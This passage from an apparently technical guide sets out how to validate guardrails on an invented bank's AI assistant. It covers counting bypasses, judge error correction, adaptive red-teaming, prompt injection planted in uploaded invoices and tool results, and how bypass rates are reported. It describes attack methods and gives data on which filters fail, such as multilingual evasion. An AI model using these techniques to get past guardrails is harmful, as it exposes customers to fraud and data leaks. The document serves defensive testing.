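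An assistant may try to meet a forbidden request but give a useless response. If a tester asks for a neighbour's balance and the assistant makes up a figure, the input filter has been bypassed but nobody's data has left the bank. The figure may be convincing enough to mislead a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which invented content led commonly used judges to report successes that had not happened.

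In some categories, a response should count as a bypass only if it is useful, but in others usefulness doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues used a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed they were, and counted only a 5 as a success. That threshold is reasonable for instructions that are dangerous only if they work, but it would be wrong for self-harm, where a brief or clumsy reply could still push someone towards it. Before testing, the validators should state in each category's definition whether a response must be useful to count.

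An output filter may also cut an answer off partway. When an application displays text as the model produces it, Microsoft's service sends each segment as it is completed and stops only when the filter detects forbidden content, so the customer has already received everything before that point. Validators should judge the part that left the platform. If it contains the neighbour's balance, the result is a harmful completion, even if the app then deletes the text from the screen. If the answer was stopped before anything forbidden was sent, the filter worked.

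A forbidden instruction can arrive inside a document. A customer might upload an invoice and ask the assistant to pay it, unaware that a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the file to send the money elsewhere. If a guardrail should have caught the hidden text and the text reached the model, that is a bypass, even though the customer meant no harm. Microsoft's check for such attacks works only if the application marks where each document begins and ends. If the bank's app leaves out the markers, the document reaches the model without being checked for these attacks.

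That case counts as a bypass and a harmful completion if the app shows the customer one payee and the payment goes to another, because the customer never confirmed that payment. If the app shows the fraudster's name and the amount, and the customer confirms both, the permission check has worked as designed, although the customer has still been defrauded. The bank may then want a stronger check.

An agent may start a forbidden action that a later step stops. If the model proposes an unconfirmed payment and the permission check rejects it, there is no bypass, because the check is meant to reject such proposals. If the permission check allows the payment and the bank's fraud system then holds it, the tester has bypassed the permission check without causing a harmful completion. A payment that the bank reverses the next day is still a harmful completion, because the money left the account and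 the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

The hardest disputes concern inputs on which the policy is unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 10 prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one prompt that a model clearly could not answer without violating the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

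At the invented bank, a tester might ask whether a named person has an account there. The disclosure policy forbids revealing balances and transactions but does not cover this question. The validators should ask the policy's owner for a written ruling rather than decide by whether the answer feels wrong. They should ask before revealing how the platform responded, since the owner might otherwise choose the ruling that suits the launch. The ruling then applies to every similar attempt, including earlier ones. Until it arrives, the validators should report the case as unresolved and leave it out of the count of bypasses.

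### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. If its error rates were the same on every platform, comparisons would still rank the platforms correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate what can happen when the error rates differ with an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time.

In a hypothetical test, two systems each give 1,000 responses, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. On system A, the judge flags 76% of the harmful responses (380) and 16% of the harmless ones (80), for a reported success rate of 46%. On system B, it flags 90% of the harmful responses (450) and 30% of the harmless ones (150), for a rate of 60%. System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally bad. The judge's overall accuracy is about 80% on both systems, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

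Real results also vary with the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two older Claude models. A judge based on fixed rules scored the attack as succeeding 24% of the time on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer.

The invented bank would face the same problem if it compared its platform before and after a repair. Suppose the engineers change the assistant's instructions to make its answers shorter. If the judge misses more harm in short answers, the reported rate will fall even if the assistant is no safer. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

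Many automated judges are also language models trained to avoid harmful material, and they sometimes refuse to grade a response that contains it. In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded 240 such refusals among 8,003 judged responses. A program that checks only for a "harmful" verdict could easily count the ungraded responses as safe.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 240 responses that the first grader refused to grade and passed them to a second grader from a different developer, which graded all of them and found 167 harmful. Of the 240, 197 came from the most successful attack method, and 152 of those were harmful. Counting refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard affected. With no safeguard, for example, the rate would have appeared to be 66% instead of 74%.

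The first grader was also inconsistent. In 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of identical prompts, it gave different verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore had it judge each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict. This reduces random errors, but a grader that consistently misjudges a kind of response will be wrong all five times.

### Correcting for known errors

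If validators know how often the judge errs, they can estimate the true rate of harmful completions. Let r be the true rate and m the rate that the judge reports. Let t be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged responses consist of correctly flagged harmful ones and wrongly flagged harmless ones, so on average:

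m = t × r + f × (1 − r)

Multiplying out the last term gives m = f + r × (t − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by (t − f) gives the correction:

r = (m − f) / (t − f)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for system B. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate disease prevalence from an imperfect test.

The formula requires t to be greater than f, since a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often gives no information. It also depends on good estimates of both. If the validators estimated system A's t of 76% from only 50 harmful responses, the true value could plausibly lie between about 64% and 88%. The corrected rate would be about 63% at the low end of that range and about 42% at the high end. Errors in f or m would add to this uncertainty.

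The correction is least useful when harmful completions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 209 responses, of which 9 are harmful. If the validators estimate the false-alarm rate at 2.1% instead of 2%, the formula's estimate of the true rate will be slightly below zero.

A corrected rate also cannot identify which of the 209 responses are harmful, and the bank needs to know this in its critical categories under the zero-success rule. It cannot identify the one harmful response that the judge missed either, and even a judge that flags nothing may have missed something.

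### When people need to review the responses

In a critical category, a person should review every response the judge flags, so that a false alarm does not block approval. Reviewing 209 responses might take a day or two, which is minor compared with wrongly delaying a launch.

People should also review responses that the automated judge refused to grade or gave conflicting verdicts on. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one of the two authors graded 618 responses, mostly of these two kinds, without seeing the automated verdicts. Where the first automated grader's five judgements had split, the author agreed with the majority verdict only 56% of the time, no better than chance. A three-to-two majority is therefore weak evidence about a critical category.

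The annotator marked 494 responses as successful attacks, while the automated graders marked 402. The graders had caught 342 of the annotator's 494, or 69%. That figure is not a suitable value for t in the formula, because the sample deliberately included the responses that were hardest to grade. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the automated verdicts with the annotator's where available, attack success rose by at most six percentage points for any safeguard. This did not change their main finding about strength, that one safeguard cut success from 74% to 3% while most of the others barely reduced it. Errors of up to six points would matter more to a bank choosing between two filters that differ by five.

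To estimate t and f properly, reviewers need random samples of both the responses the judge flagged and those it cleared. If they review only flagged responses, they learn how many alarms were false but not how much harm the judge missed. They also need to weight each sample by the number of responses it represents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) includes human review of a sample in the minimum evaluation for any application built on a language model.

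If harmful completions are rare, a random sample of cleared responses may contain very few harmful ones that the judge missed. The invented bank's validators could collect more examples by running the same tests on a copy of the platform with its filters switched off. The judge may make different mistakes on that copy's responses, so the resulting estimate of t is only a rough guide to the judge's performance on the real platform.

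Human reviewers also make mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator graded 124 responses a second time and gave the same verdict on 93% of them. For critical categories, the bank should have two people grade each response separately, without knowing which version of the platform produced it, and bring in a third if they disagree.

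## Which inputs the validator should try

A test that finds no bypasses may mean the guardrails are strong, or that the testers sent only inputs that almost any guardrail would block. Before testing, validators therefore need to decide which inputs they will send, by which routes and with how much effort, and to record what they will leave out.

### The test grid

A test plan can be a grid with four dimensions: guardrail category, route into the platform, language, and the skill and persistence of the tester. The invented bank's platform has five routes. Customers can type in the chat or upload a file. The assistant can retrieve a document, such as a page from the bank's help site, or receive a tool result, such as the reference line that a stranger typed on an incoming payment. A program can also send requests to the gateway's interface without using the app.

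| Category | Chat | Uploaded file | Retrieved document | Tool result | Direct interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data (critical) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Payments without confirmation (critical) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Encouragement of self-harm (critical) | Full | Full | Basic | Basic | Full |
| Unlicensed investment advice | Basic | Basic | Basic | None | None |
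| Abusive language | Basic | Basic | None | None | None |

"Basic" means a fixed list of prepared inputs, and "full" adds testers who change their approach as they learn. The validators should explain any decision to test less. For example, the bank does only light testing for self-harm in retrieved documents and tool results because attackers are likely to plant instructions there to steal money but unlikely to do so to harm a customer in despair.

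The bank offers its app in English and Spanish, but customers can write in any language. Llama Guard let through 95% of the harmful Bengali requests that Wang and colleagues tried. The validators therefore add a third language that the filter's maker does not list as tested. They also plan for three kinds of tester: a curious customer who tries a few times, an amateur who copies published methods, and a specialist who has several days.

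Five categories, five routes, three languages and three kinds of tester make 225 combinations. Software testers often cover only every pair of values, such as every route in every language, which here takes as few as 25 combinations. This approach would miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, so the critical categories need more combinations.

Testers can use several types of attack within each cell. They can make a request plainly, disguise its purpose, change its form, spread it over several messages, plant instructions in material the assistant will read, or use a program to search for wording that gets through. Plain requests belong in the plan because further testing is unnecessary if the guardrail misses them.

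### Why one average is not enough

How much a guardrail catches varies greatly by category. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on examples from eight domains. In finance, which covered topics such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% of the unsafe examples, while three filters caught none. One of the three was Microsoft's, which screens mainly for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. These results don't cover the invented bank's payment or disclosure categories, which depend on who the customer is.

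Whether a request arrives as text or as an image can matter even more than its category. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 harmful requests in both formats. WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, blocked all 100 text requests. It blocked none of the images, harmful or harmless, because no image reached it. A filter that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in each format.

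The validator needs separate tests for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents with such instructions. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool-use scenarios, 3.1% when agents operated a computer screen and 2.5% in coding. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, but attacks on it still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants could see the whole conversation, knew which action to aim for and chose their own targets, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would achieve.

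A tester's skill and persistence can determine whether a test finds anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its experts on two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked across many forbidden biological requests on the first system, but more than seven hours to develop a new method for the second. A one-day test by an amateur would probably have caught the first weakness and missed the second.

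### The exact production configuration

Validators need the platform exactly as customers will use it, because small differences can change the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts and retested five of them with different instruction templates. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, while that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one percentage point.

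A test can also give a guardrail information that it would not have in production. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30% of disguised requests when it received them as an attacker would send them, but 98% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the original requests behind the disguise. Some published test programs make this mistake by default because they store only one version of each prompt. The invented bank's validators could avoid it by sending every input through the routes that customers and outsiders use.

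The order of the filters is also part of the configuration. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the same seven safeguards in a different sequence form a different system, because one safeguard may alter what the next one receives.

The bank's engineers freeze a release, and the validators record the version of every component, then check at the end that nothing has changed. If the model's supplier updates it halfway through, the earlier results apply only to the old version. Some controls also slow testing down. For example, the production platform might suspend an account after several suspicious messages. The validators can run some tests with that control on, to see whether it works, and others with it off, to learn what a patient attacker with many accounts could do.

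### Inputs the developer has not seen

Hiding test prompts from the bank's engineers is not enough if the prompts are public, because a guardrail model may have learned them during training. This problem, called contamination, can make a guardrail look much better than it is.

Of Young's 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, at 6.5 points, but it classified only 56.2% of the published prompts correctly.

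These falls partly reflect the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the published set but only 10 of the new one, so a guardrail that allows almost everything will score much better on the first. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell by 26.2 points almost entirely because of the mix, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the published set but about a third of those in the new one, so the mix alone does not explain its fall.

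Contamination may explain that drop, but Young accepts that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because they put harmful requests in plausible professional settings, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. They were all single messages in English, and there were only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about eight points. Whatever the cause of the drop, a supplier's score on published prompts gives a bank poor evidence about new ones.

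The invented bank's validators can write new inputs from its own policies, past fraud cases and customer complaints. They should be careful about collecting inputs by attacking a weak system. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Validators who test a strong platform with attacks that beat a weak one could therefore see none succeed and be reassured, even though skilled attackers could still get past its guardrails.

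### Testers who adapt

In a fixed test, the tester sends inputs prepared in advance. In an adaptive test, the tester uses each response to adjust the next attempt, as a real attacker would. A series of such attempts is called a campaign.

Fixed tests can badly underestimate what an attacker could achieve. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes a test of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its UK counterpart then developed attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the rise did not come from repeating the same task until something worked. The model and the attacks are now old, but the gap is still a good reason not to rely on fixed tests alone.

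*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against recent defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero in fixed tests. Kang and colleagues took unsafe examples that five strong guardrails had all caught and used feedback from models to refine attacks on them. In finance, WildGuard then missed 3.6% and Granite Guardian 5B missed 84.2%. Before the attacks, they had caught 77.1% and 74.3% of unsafe finance examples, so an ordinary test would have given a bank little reason to prefer either.

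A guardrail that stops one kind of attack can also fail against another. One filter that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked every prompt from an attack that produced unnatural text but none from an attack that produced fluent sentences. The guard model that had cut harmful completions to 3% let 19% through when they used a second adaptive method with about a thirtieth of the computation.

However, adapting attacks does not always help much. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a program that wrote new attacks for each target did better than a fixed set by 8.3 percentage points, and 64.8% of its successes came on the first of five attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors developed at Google, found that several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round. Both studies used automated attackers, whereas CAISI's large gain came from experts working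 on one model. Validators who run an automated attacker for several rounds should therefore not assume that this is equivalent to an expert campaign. They also need to compare the results with those from the same number of unadapted attempts, or they may attribute to adaptation gains that came from making more attempts.

Testers should follow each attack campaign to its end. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines commercial attack-testing services on realistic applications, describes an agent that refused a request at first but later disclosed confidential notes. It also cautions that a cooperative reply or a tool call may advance an attack without achieving its aim. In its banking scenario, only a completed transaction counted as success.

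Competitions can bring in more testers than a bank could employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once, and recommends competitions for finding new attacks on models that resist known ones. A bank is unlikely to let the public attack an unreleased platform, but it could invite a few dozen outside specialists to attack a rehearsal copy.

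Fixed tests are still worth running. They are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they allow a fair comparison between two versions of the platform because the inputs stay the same. The validators should run them first, so that specialists do not spend days finding weaknesses that these tests would have exposed in an hour.

### A run without guardrails

Validators can find out what the guardrails contribute by running the same inputs on a test copy of the platform with the guardrails switched off. Otherwise they may credit a filter with refusals that came from the model. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard disguised text requests as an attacker would send them, it produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the models behind it produced the rest.

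Alotaibi and Ahmed compared seven safeguards with an undefended run, in which 74% of attempts produced harmful completions (95% confidence interval 69% to 79%). Of the six safeguards other than the guard model, five left the rate inside that interval, so the test could not distinguish them from no defence. The sixth lowered it to 65%. Nearly all the protection came from the guard model, but a bank that had bought all seven might believe it had seven layers of protection.

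Testing without a guardrail matters just as much for agents' actions. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested agents built on four models in 400 scenarios under four conditions, for 6,400 runs in total. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs. Checking only the agent's text lowered this to 8.1%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Checking each tool call before it ran lowered the rate to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise a rejected plan lowered it to 7.1%. The differences among the three guardrails were too small to rank them.

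The text check did worst in financial transactions, where the invented bank would need it most. Unsafe calls rose from 4.5% without a guardrail to 6.5% with the text check. With 320 runs in each condition, that is only about six more unsafe calls and may be chance, but it doesn't support relying on text filters to control payments. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes the guardrail, so a bank should want its own test before relying on the reduction of about a third.

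Testing can reveal little about a guardrail if the model refuses nearly every request without one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 6% of requests in images succeeded on one model without a guardrail, so a filter had little to prevent. On a more compliant model, 60% succeeded without a guardrail. The filter that could read images cut this to 2%, while two text-only filters left it at 59% and 61%. Validators who tested the filters only on the first model might have concluded that all three were adequate.

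### A positive control

A positive control is a system known to be weak, which validators attack to check that their method can find weaknesses. If they find none there, a result of zero on the real platform means little. An undefended run can serve as a positive control if the model is compliant enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar reason for choosing an older, weakly trained model as their main target. Attacks on a more resistant model succeeded too rarely for them to compare the safeguards.

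The invented bank could test whether the validators can find a faulty permission check or cache by making a rehearsal copy with deliberate faults. Switching off the content filters would not test this. In one version, the permission check might accept a confirmation from an earlier payment. In another, the cache might ignore which customer had asked. Someone outside the test team should plant the faults and keep a list of them, so that the testers search as they would on the real platform.

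The planted faults should vary in difficulty, because finding an easy one shows little more than that the testers tried the obvious attacks. The rerun attacks from the competition showed that methods that defeat a weak model may never work on a strong one, so some faults should be about as hard to find as those a determined attacker might discover. The validators also need controls in each language and on each route they test, because a team that finds every fault in English chat may still be unable to recognise a harmful reply in Spanish.

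### Legitimate inputs

Validators also include legitimate inputs, because a platform that blocked everything would have no bypasses. They measure the over-blocking rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that the guardrails wrongly block.

Adding guardrails can sharply raise the rate at which a platform refuses harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each of their threshold-based filters to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the full stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts. The estimate from combining the safeguards' separate test results was 60%, so validators need to measure over-blocking on the assembled platform.

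The most informative legitimate inputs closely resemble the forbidden ones. Kang and colleagues created safe counterparts to their unsafe examples, on the same topics but with acceptable intentions. The invented bank could pair a request for a neighbour's balance with a request for the balance of an account the customer holds jointly with that neighbour. A filter that treats both requests the same way is responding to the topic rather than to whether the customer is entitled to the information.

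Legitimate payments deserve particular attention. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 harmless cases that its guardrail for tool calls had flagged, and 43.6% were ordinary uses of sensitive tools. Paying a bill is such a use. One guardrail in *AgentRedBench* flagged a larger share of real harmless traffic (13.6%) than of attacks (9.8%).

Choosing a guardrail can involve a trade-off. In Young's test, LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy on new prompts, at 51.0%, but it classified only 64.1% of harmless prompts correctly. Validators should run legitimate inputs through the same configuration as the attacks. Otherwise, the engineers could use strict thresholds for the security test and relaxed ones for the customer trial, and report favorable results from both.

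### Do public test sets resemble real traffic?

Many engineers object, largely correctly, that public test sets look nothing like what customers write. Across the models Young tested, prompts that people had used to attack chatbots produced errors 56.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% for the categories of a standard research set. In this case, the research set made the guardrails look better than they would have against real attackers.

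Public sets also cannot cover a bank's own policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models and configurable guardrails written rules for particular applications and tested whether they could identify which ones a conversation had broken. The best model identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when they also used unfamiliar concepts. This measure is strict because one missed rule makes the whole answer wrong, whereas a filter may only need to detect that some rule was broken. The drop still matters to the invented bank because its disclosure rules have exceptions for joint accounts, guardians and executors.

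Production traffic would be a better source. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail already in service, with test sets for six new threats drawn from real traffic and kept separate from the training examples. A bank that has not yet launched its assistant has no such traffic, and a pilot with real customers would count as production. The bank does have call-centre transcripts, branch enquiries and messages from its existing secure mailbox. Once names and account numbers are replaced, these can supply realistic legitimate inputs, although people may write differently to a machine.

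Attack inputs do not need to resemble average traffic, because an attacker will use whatever works. An input that no ordinary customer would send still matters if it makes the platform move money. Validators should draw legitimate inputs from real conversations as far as possible, and choose attacks for the weaknesses they might reveal. Public test sets remain useful for checking that the test equipment works and for roughly comparing suppliers.

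### When to stop

Bypass testing has no natural stopping point. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and did not level off. AISI's experts needed more than six hours to find a general bypass method on their second system. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

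If the validators decide when to stop during testing, they can influence the result without meaning to. They may stop before any bypass succeeds if they are under pressure to approve, or continue until one does if they distrust the project. The invented bank's plan therefore fixes the number of prepared inputs and the hours of skilled work for each cell before testing begins. For payments through uploaded files, it might require 200 prepared inputs and two specialists working separately for three days each.

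No regulator or standard specifies the number of hours, so the bank has to justify its choice. A reasonable starting point is how long an attacker would think it worthwhile to keep trying. A flaw that let someone empty accounts would be worth weeks of work to an attacker, while few people would spend a day getting the assistant to be rude.

The plan also needs a rule for unfinished leads. A specialist who is close to getting past the permission check on the last afternoon should be able to claim one extension, of a length fixed in advance, and the head of digital banking should not be able to refuse it. One confirmed bypass in a critical category is enough to block approval, but testing should continue through the rest of the grid because the engineers need to know every weakness before they rebuild anything.

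Validators can save effort on fixed tests with many repeated runs by using a statistical stopping rule. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends repetition when an estimate reaches a precision chosen beforehand or has stopped changing, and records the reason for every stop. In trials on public tests of ability, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97%. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of the test may be to find one rare success. Critical categories will usually be in that range, so the invented bank would save most on legitimate inputs and non-critical categories. The rule does not suit adaptive campaigns, because a tester's fortieth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first.

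## How the bypass rate is defined and reported

The bypass rate is a simple fraction:

bypass rate = bypasses ÷ attempts

An attempt is one submission of one test input. To interpret the bypass rate, a reader also needs to know what the testers counted as a bypass, how many times they tried each input, which category and route they tested, how the engineers configured the platform, and when the test took place. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a different attack method or scoring rule changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

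The invented bank's validators have run their fixed test of the app's chat in English. In each category they submitted 100 forbidden inputs five times each, for a total of 500 attempts. They also submitted 100 legitimate inputs once each to measure over-blocking.

| Category | Bypasses in 500 attempts | Rate per attempt | Forbidden inputs that got through at least once, of 100 | Legitimate inputs wrongly blocked, of 100 |
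|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data (critical) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| Payments without confirmation (critical) | 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 3 |
| Encouragement of self-harm (critical) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 11 |
| Unlicensed investment advice | 12 | 2.4% | 7 | 9 |
| Abusive language | 20 | 4.0% | 4 | 2 |

### Attempts, inputs and campaigns

For investment advice, a single attempt got past the guardrail 2.4% of the time, but 7% of inputs got past it at least once in five attempts. The higher figure applies to someone willing to send the same request five times.

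Whether bypasses are counted per attempt or per input can change which category ranks worse. Abusive language has a higher bypass rate than investment advice per attempt (4.0% against 2.4%) but a lower one per input (4% against 7%), because all 20 of its bypasses came from four inputs that got through on every try. Engineers can reliably reproduce those four bypasses, whereas an advice input that worked once in five tries may take many runs to reproduce.

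Chance affects these counts, so validators should report a range with each rate. One common choice is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 bypasses in 500 attempts, this gives roughly 1.4% to 4.1%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but they are not. If each attempt had a separate 2.4% chance of success, about 11 of the 100 inputs would have got through at least once, but only seven did. Five tries of one input therefore provide less information than one try each of five inputs, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula suggests. Treating each input as one trial avoids this particular problem and gives a range of 3.4% to 13.7% for the share of inputs that got through at least once (seven in 100).

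The validators also have to decide whether to keep trying an input after it bypasses the guardrail. If they had stopped at the first bypass, they would have recorded seven bypasses for investment advice in slightly fewer than 500 attempts, a rate of about 1.4% or 1.5% instead of 2.4%. Either procedure is acceptable if the report states which one was used. The bank completes all five tries so that every input counts equally in the per-attempt rate.

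Published reports sometimes mix units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur describes the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported that four of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four prompts in 328 is 1.2%, but the number of harmful responses could have been from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses. The exact number of harmful responses would have been more useful, because users receive responses. In nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful events and an exact denominator.

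When skilled testers adapt as they go, validators should calculate the bypass rate per campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. Suppose two of the bank's specialists each attack payments for three days without sharing notes, and one gets through. The validators should report one success in two campaigns. Dividing by the 400 messages the specialists sent would give 0.25% and make a serious weakness look negligible.

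Some attempts never reach the guardrail. If the validators plant instructions in 100 documents and the assistant opens only 40 of them, two bypasses amount to 2% of the planted documents but 5% of those opened. In its tests of a browser extension, Anthropic counts only the attacks a model encounters, because models navigate websites differently and so encounter different numbers of attacks. On that basis, it reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The bank's report should give the bypass rate with both denominators, since the rate per planted document also depends on how often the assistant opens documents.

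### What repeated tries do

Attackers can try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of bypassing a guardrail, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In practice, success usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts, as published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks that try to make an AI agent break its rules. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the results from Anthropic's chart.

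| Tries | Measured success | Success expected if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap probably exists because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks have a 10% chance per try against half of the targets and no chance against the rest. They would succeed 5% of the time with one try, 33% with ten and 50% with a hundred, after which further tries would hardly help. These invented numbers are fairly close to the measured pattern.

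Testers therefore can't reliably convert a single-try rate into a rate for many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same thing when they varied the settings of two older Llama models. Single-try success stayed near 20% at most settings, but success over 49 tries rose at settings that made the answers more varied. At those settings, many prompts went from almost no chance of success per try to a small chance, which made a difference only over repeated tries.

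The ranking of models can also change with the number of tries. In the chart that Willison transcribes, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro at one try (12.6% against 12.5%) but better at a hundred (87.8% against 92.0%). Validators should measure attack success at the number of tries they expect from an attacker. For the invented bank, that could be five for a curious customer and several hundred for someone trying to steal money.

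### How a rate loses its definition

A VentureBeat article comparing the safety documents of AI developers attributed Gray Swan's three figures for Opus 4.5 to coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports those figures and a separate coding test. In the coding test, an automated attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Those rates are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Without it, they were 0.7% and 17.5%. A bank choosing a coding assistant from the article would have overestimated the risk from a single attempt by a factor of 7 to 16.

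For the benchmark, Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked against several models, so 4.7% is the success rate of unusually effective attacks, not of what an ordinary user might send.

In the card's tests of computer use, in which the model operates a screen, the attack success rate varied with configuration. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack, even over 200 attempts. Without it, attackers succeeded in 28.6% of cases at 200 attempts, or 14.3% when Anthropic added its safeguards. The same safeguards appeared to make an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more vulnerable, since success at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%.

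That rise is probably noise. The table doesn't give the number of test scenarios, but 14 would produce all the 200-attempt percentages. If there were 14, then with safeguards the count fell from four scenarios to two for Opus and rose from 12 to 13 for Sonnet. Both changes are too small to show much, which would be obvious if the table gave counts as well as percentages.

A short summary can also omit the rate's unit. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the system card for the newer Claude Fable 5 by reporting a coding attack rate of 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. A reader can't tell from those numbers whether 0.41% is the share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is the share of attempts, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 of them would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

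### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates the survival of future patients. A threat model defines that quantity by specifying what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions under which they work, such as their access and resources. Testers then approximate the threat model with a particular judge, list of inputs and method of attack.

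For the invented bank's 2.4%, success means that the input filter allows a request for personal investment advice. The attacker is a customer who uses the chat and doesn't adapt, and the attacker's goals are those in the validators' 100 inputs. The figure does not predict how many customers will get past the filter, because most customers will never ask for anything forbidden and a few may try much harder than the attacker in the test.

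According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is sound when the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each measured rate is a valid estimate of its own quantity. Judges that make different errors on different systems break the second condition, as discussed earlier. The first condition can fail even when every rate is measured perfectly.

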